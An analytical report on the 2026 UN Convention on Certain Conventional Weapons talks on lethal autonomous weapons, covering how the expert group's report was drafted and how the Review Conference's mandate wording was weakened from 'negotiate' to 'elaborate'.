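The definition became paragraph 25 of the 2026 report. On the evening of 4 September, before the GGE adopted it, in den Bosch read out his understanding of it, according to the United Nations transcript. He understood the words "is capable of" to govern the whole paragraph, so a system's intended purpose or primary function does not matter, and a manufacturer cannot avoid the definition by calling an armed drone a surveillance drone. The GGE had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them.

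He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a category remains covered. The radar-hunting munition would thus fall within paragraph 25 if its operators gave it only a library of radar types, but probably not if they had picked out the radars of one particular battery.

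Nobody disputed this reading when the chair invited comments. But it is his explanation, and the paragraph itself does not state it, so a government may later argue for a different reading. Even so, the result is broader than Varella had reason to expect in August 2024.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The August 2024 text also stated that a weapon's effects "must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" so that armies could use it lawfully. Roughly, users should be able to foresee what the weapon will do and count on it to do that, and investigators should be able to reconstruct what it did and why.

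Russia wanted to delete the paragraph because its four terms were not legal categories. The United States said that existing IHL did not require them and that they did not belong in a legal instrument. These objections have some merit, since "explainable" has no settled legal meaning and states could apply it very differently. But Pakistan pointed out that the GGE would not have needed a three-year mandate merely to readopt its old conclusions. Sari defends the terms on practical grounds, arguing that commanders should delegate a task to a machine only if they can anticipate how it will perform and account for its performance afterwards.

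The requirement was still in the November 2024 version. By December 2025 it had been removed, and the text referred instead to effects that those responsible could adequately anticipate and control. In January 2026, observers asked for the requirement to be restored. It returned in June, now applied to the weapon's critical functions, and remained in the July draft.

On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, acknowledged that some delegations did not accept certain terms in the paragraph as IHL terms. He kept them because many other delegations considered the paragraph important, and added an explanation of what the terms meant, according to the United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch says the report that the GGE adopted less than two days later contains none of the four terms, and it names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

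Some of the substance probably survived. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee the following week that the report requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. That requirement covers much of what "predictable" was meant to achieve, but much less of what "traceable" was meant to achieve, and traceability matters most after a strike has gone wrong.

### From the July draft to the September report

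ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty but asked for additions. Many of the later changes went against these requests.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four terms from "predictable" to "explainable" | Absent | Present | Absent |
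| Manufacture and transfer of systems that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with exceptions | Present | Absent |
| Design and development | Present | Present | Absent |
| Ethical considerations | Present | Present | Absent |
| Human rights law by name | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Ban on systems that target people | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The final report still restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL. The July draft also prohibited the use of a system if users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires, and this prohibition appears to have survived. It is more useful than the circular sentence of 2023 because it sets a condition that a military lawyer can check before an attack.

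The paragraph on manufacture and transfer was removed on 3 September. In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" could weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. The earlier wording let states keep prohibited systems for training and for developing countermeasures, which some observers had called a loophole.

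The July draft required human judgement and control and set out measures for providing them. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists these measures: a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time and area, human approval for changes to the mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon. According to in den Bosch, the final report also specifies measures.

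The wording of the requirement seems to have moved towards the American position. In March 2026 the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Human Rights Watch asked the GGE on 1 September to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Three days later Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment" in the text, where "human" can be read as describing only the judgment. Türkiye added that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. In den Bosch seems to have used the same word order the following week, though the automatic transcript garbles his words. Russia told the preparatory committee that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

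There is also some doubt about which law the human must uphold. The July draft referred to applicable international law, "in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch says the final report narrows this to IHL alone, but in den Bosch described it as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be wider.

Neither formula suits the states that wanted human rights law in the text. Sixteen of them, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, had asked for it in August 2024, along with international criminal law and ethics. The argument for leaving human rights law out is that the CCW deals with armed conflict. Amnesty International replied at the August session that weapons regularly pass from armies to police and border forces.

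The ICRC proposed two additions, both about targets. One would have limited autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The November 2024 text contained this limit, the December 2025 version changed it to "military objects", and the July draft dropped it. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it. A tank is much less likely to change status this way.

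The other proposed ban would have covered weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the organisation's law and policy blog on 3 December, repeats the case for this ban.

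## What the 2023 mandate and the 2026 deadline produced

The GGE's September 2026 report is not binding, and the parties had never asked for a binding text. In November 2023 they asked the group to consider and formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging ...". Elements are draft content, such as a definition or a prohibition, that states could later put into an agreement. An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration, and the mandate left that choice open. A state that rejected all new law could therefore help draft the elements without accepting that a treaty should follow.

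The group was to meet for ten days a year, finish "preferably before the end of 2025" and report to the Seventh Review Conference, according to the UN record of the meeting. Separately from the convention, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC had jointly called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026.

It was reasonable to read the mandate as a step towards negotiation. A year earlier the parties had asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and a list of good practices would have satisfied that request. Now the group had to write a single text and deliver it to a conference. Once the text existed, the parties would mainly have to decide its legal form. Even China told the November 2023 meeting that it would support a binding ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, once states agreed on definitions and the conditions were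 right.

Varella and Acheson did not consider the mandate real progress because it was not a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, although they allowed that the GGE might build agreement on what a treaty should contain. Whether they were right depends on why states object to a treaty. A draft can reassure states that worry about what a treaty would say, but drafting only uses up time if states do not want to be bound at all.

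### The joint statements and the September report

The GGE did not finish by the end of 2025, but its draft gained supporters. In September 2025, 42 countries backed it in Brazil's joint statement, and by August 2026 Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. These states were saying that the draft was good enough to start from, which is more specific than saying they wanted a treaty.

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September, at the end of its last session. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that 128 countries had agreed to it, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That number is the convention's full membership, including any parties that sent no delegation. The chair had by then removed several passages that Russia and the United States disliked. The report made no recommendation about the next step, so a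 party could accept it and still oppose negotiations in November.

### Rival plans for the Review Conference

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the Review Conference's main committees, proposed that states negotiate a protocol and complete a draft by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed a faster timetable, with a draft protocol in 2027, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

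Schialer's plan was slower but offered more negotiating time. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) gives the figures as 15 days in each of two years, against 25 days in one. Under the 2023 mandate, the GGE took three years to meet for 30 days. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, so his judgements lean the same way as the CCW Report's.

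Several European governments wanted something less than a protocol. Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Germany backed an "international instrument" and France a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. The French proposal could let states adopt binding rules where they agree without waiting to settle the rest. But every disputed rule could end up in the non-binding part, and those are the rules that would change what armies do.

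The United Kingdom had earlier proposed a manual on existing law. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and the United States resisted binding rules at the conference. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but it fits what most of these states had said in the GGE.

The American position is better documented. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Its defence department had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. In late October the United States had joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in voting against a General Assembly text that urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Russia preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations and had the least reason to want a deadline.

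### A week without an agenda

Russia nearly kept the conference from discussing any of these plans. The parties to two existing protocols, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and booby traps, held their yearly meetings on 12 and 13 November, just before the conference opened. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda. Russia wanted to restrict when observers could speak, as it had in earlier years.

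*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes the conditions, which resembled those of 2024. But observers would now share a single slot at the end of the day, and the whole slot would end if any party complained that an observer had been political. Russia's main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

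Ireland called the last condition "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany argued that it would take powers away from the conference's president. These objections are strong because a single complaint about one speaker would have silenced all the others. The United States and the United Kingdom also criticised the Russian terms, though both opposed or resisted the binding rules that most observers wanted.

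Russia blocked the agenda when the Review Conference opened on 16 November, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported the same day. With neither the agenda nor the rules of procedure adopted, the parties worked informally for the rest of the week, without observers. Excluding observers did little to protect Russia from European criticism, since all 27 EU members are parties and can speak for themselves. It affected the Red Cross and the campaign groups more, because they are not parties.

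Because the bargaining took place behind closed doors, accounts of it come from delegates who talked to reporters and campaigners. Those with a grievance may have talked the most, which could skew the accounts.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

A large majority wanted a treaty. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states halfway through the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point*), and Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) puts the number at around 100. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up about three-quarters of its membership, far more than Article 8 requires for a negotiating conference, if they were willing to force one.

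By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, the usual mark for disputed wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording from then to Saturday morning. Comparing that account with the two earlier mandates shows where the final verb came from.

| Text | What states would do | What they would produce |
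|---|---|---|
| Mandate of November 2022 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "Possible measures" |
| Mandate of November 2023 | "Consider and formulate, by consensus" | "A set of elements of an instrument" |
| Schialer's proposal, 23 October 2026 | Negotiate | A protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
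| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2 am | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final decision, Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

The parties ended up using the same verb as in 2022, but applied it to an instrument instead of "possible measures". This is more ambitious, because the measures could have been a list of options, whereas an instrument has to be one agreed text. It is some progress in four years, though not much. The GGE is to report back in 2028, and the parties have still not decided whether the instrument will be binding. They would also need consensus to make it a protocol.

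The supporters of a treaty gave up a good deal on the last night. They first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", which was close to the French idea, and then dropped the presumption. The draft mandate already described the new text as mainly clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Russia has always said that existing law is enough, so a protocol that mostly restated it should have been about the least objectionable kind. Russia still refused, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any sort.

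This answers, at least for Russia, the question that divided the two readings of the 2023 mandate. Three years of drafting had removed much of the content Russia disliked, and it still objected to the word "negotiate". The answer is less clear for the United States. It had argued all week for optional guidelines, and *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that lists it among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a ban. But nobody can tell whether the United States would have blocked the 2 am text on its own, because Russia blocked it first. Still, there is more evidence of American resistance here than in the procedural disputes of 2022 to 2024, when the United States usually sided with the majority.

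The states that wanted a treaty also had a veto. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had told them to reject any mandate without a specified outcome, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Any one of the seven countries could have followed that advice and blocked the decision, but none did. Stanciuc reports that a Brazilian diplomat told Politico they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

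Their fear shows why the consensus rule favours one side even though every party has the same power to object. Russia was content with existing law and could accept the conference failing, while Austria or Brazil risked losing the talks altogether. In any such bargain, the side that can live with no decision gets most of what it wants. Failure would, however, have given the treaty's supporters a very good reason to start negotiations elsewhere, and they themselves chose not to use it.

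Officials described the result more warmly than campaigners did. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement", though she also said the glass could be half full or half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward", but a Swiss ambassador had presided over the conference. Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still work. One campaigner called the deal a "nothing burger". The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a treaty.

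The more favorable view is justified in comparison with the 2023 mandate, because the GGE now has to produce an instrument and not just parts of one. The parties dropped the protocol and the negotiations from Schialer's proposal and kept only the date.

Some supporters of a treaty were already considering a process outside the CCW before the week began. Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" like those that produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Belgium had warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would badly weaken confidence in the convention, but it was among the states that softened their position in the final hours.

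### The newsletter's forecasts

Acheson's May 2023 forecast, one of several in the CCW Report, was right about the ten days but wrong about the mandate. The change of mandate led to the set of elements. Without those elements, 70 states would have had no draft to support, and there would probably have been no proposal for a protocol in 2026.

Varella and Acheson then predicted that the new mandate would not lead to negotiations. They were right about the Review Conference. Their explanation, that the drafters had designed the wording to create an illusion, is less convincing. Nothing in the 2023 mandate prevented the parties from agreeing to negotiate in 2026, and most of them tried to. A few states stopped them by objecting in 2026, and could have done so whatever the 2023 mandate said.

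The count of 98 in November bears out Varella's claim of March 2026 that most states were ready for the next step.

The September 2024 forecast is harder to assess because it depends on what "a meaningful outcome" means. After that summer's dispute over the definition, Varella judged the group to be far from such an outcome. Two years later, the group agreed on a report that contains a shared description of the weapons and some conditions on their use. If that is a meaningful outcome, Varella was too pessimistic.

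But the agreement is consistent with Varella's judgement if "meaningful" means rules that states must follow. The parties reached consensus on a text with no legal status, which each could accept without changing anything it does. The Review Conference came close to testing whether the same parties would go further. Eleven weeks after allowing the report to pass, they could not agree to include the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in a mandate for more talks.
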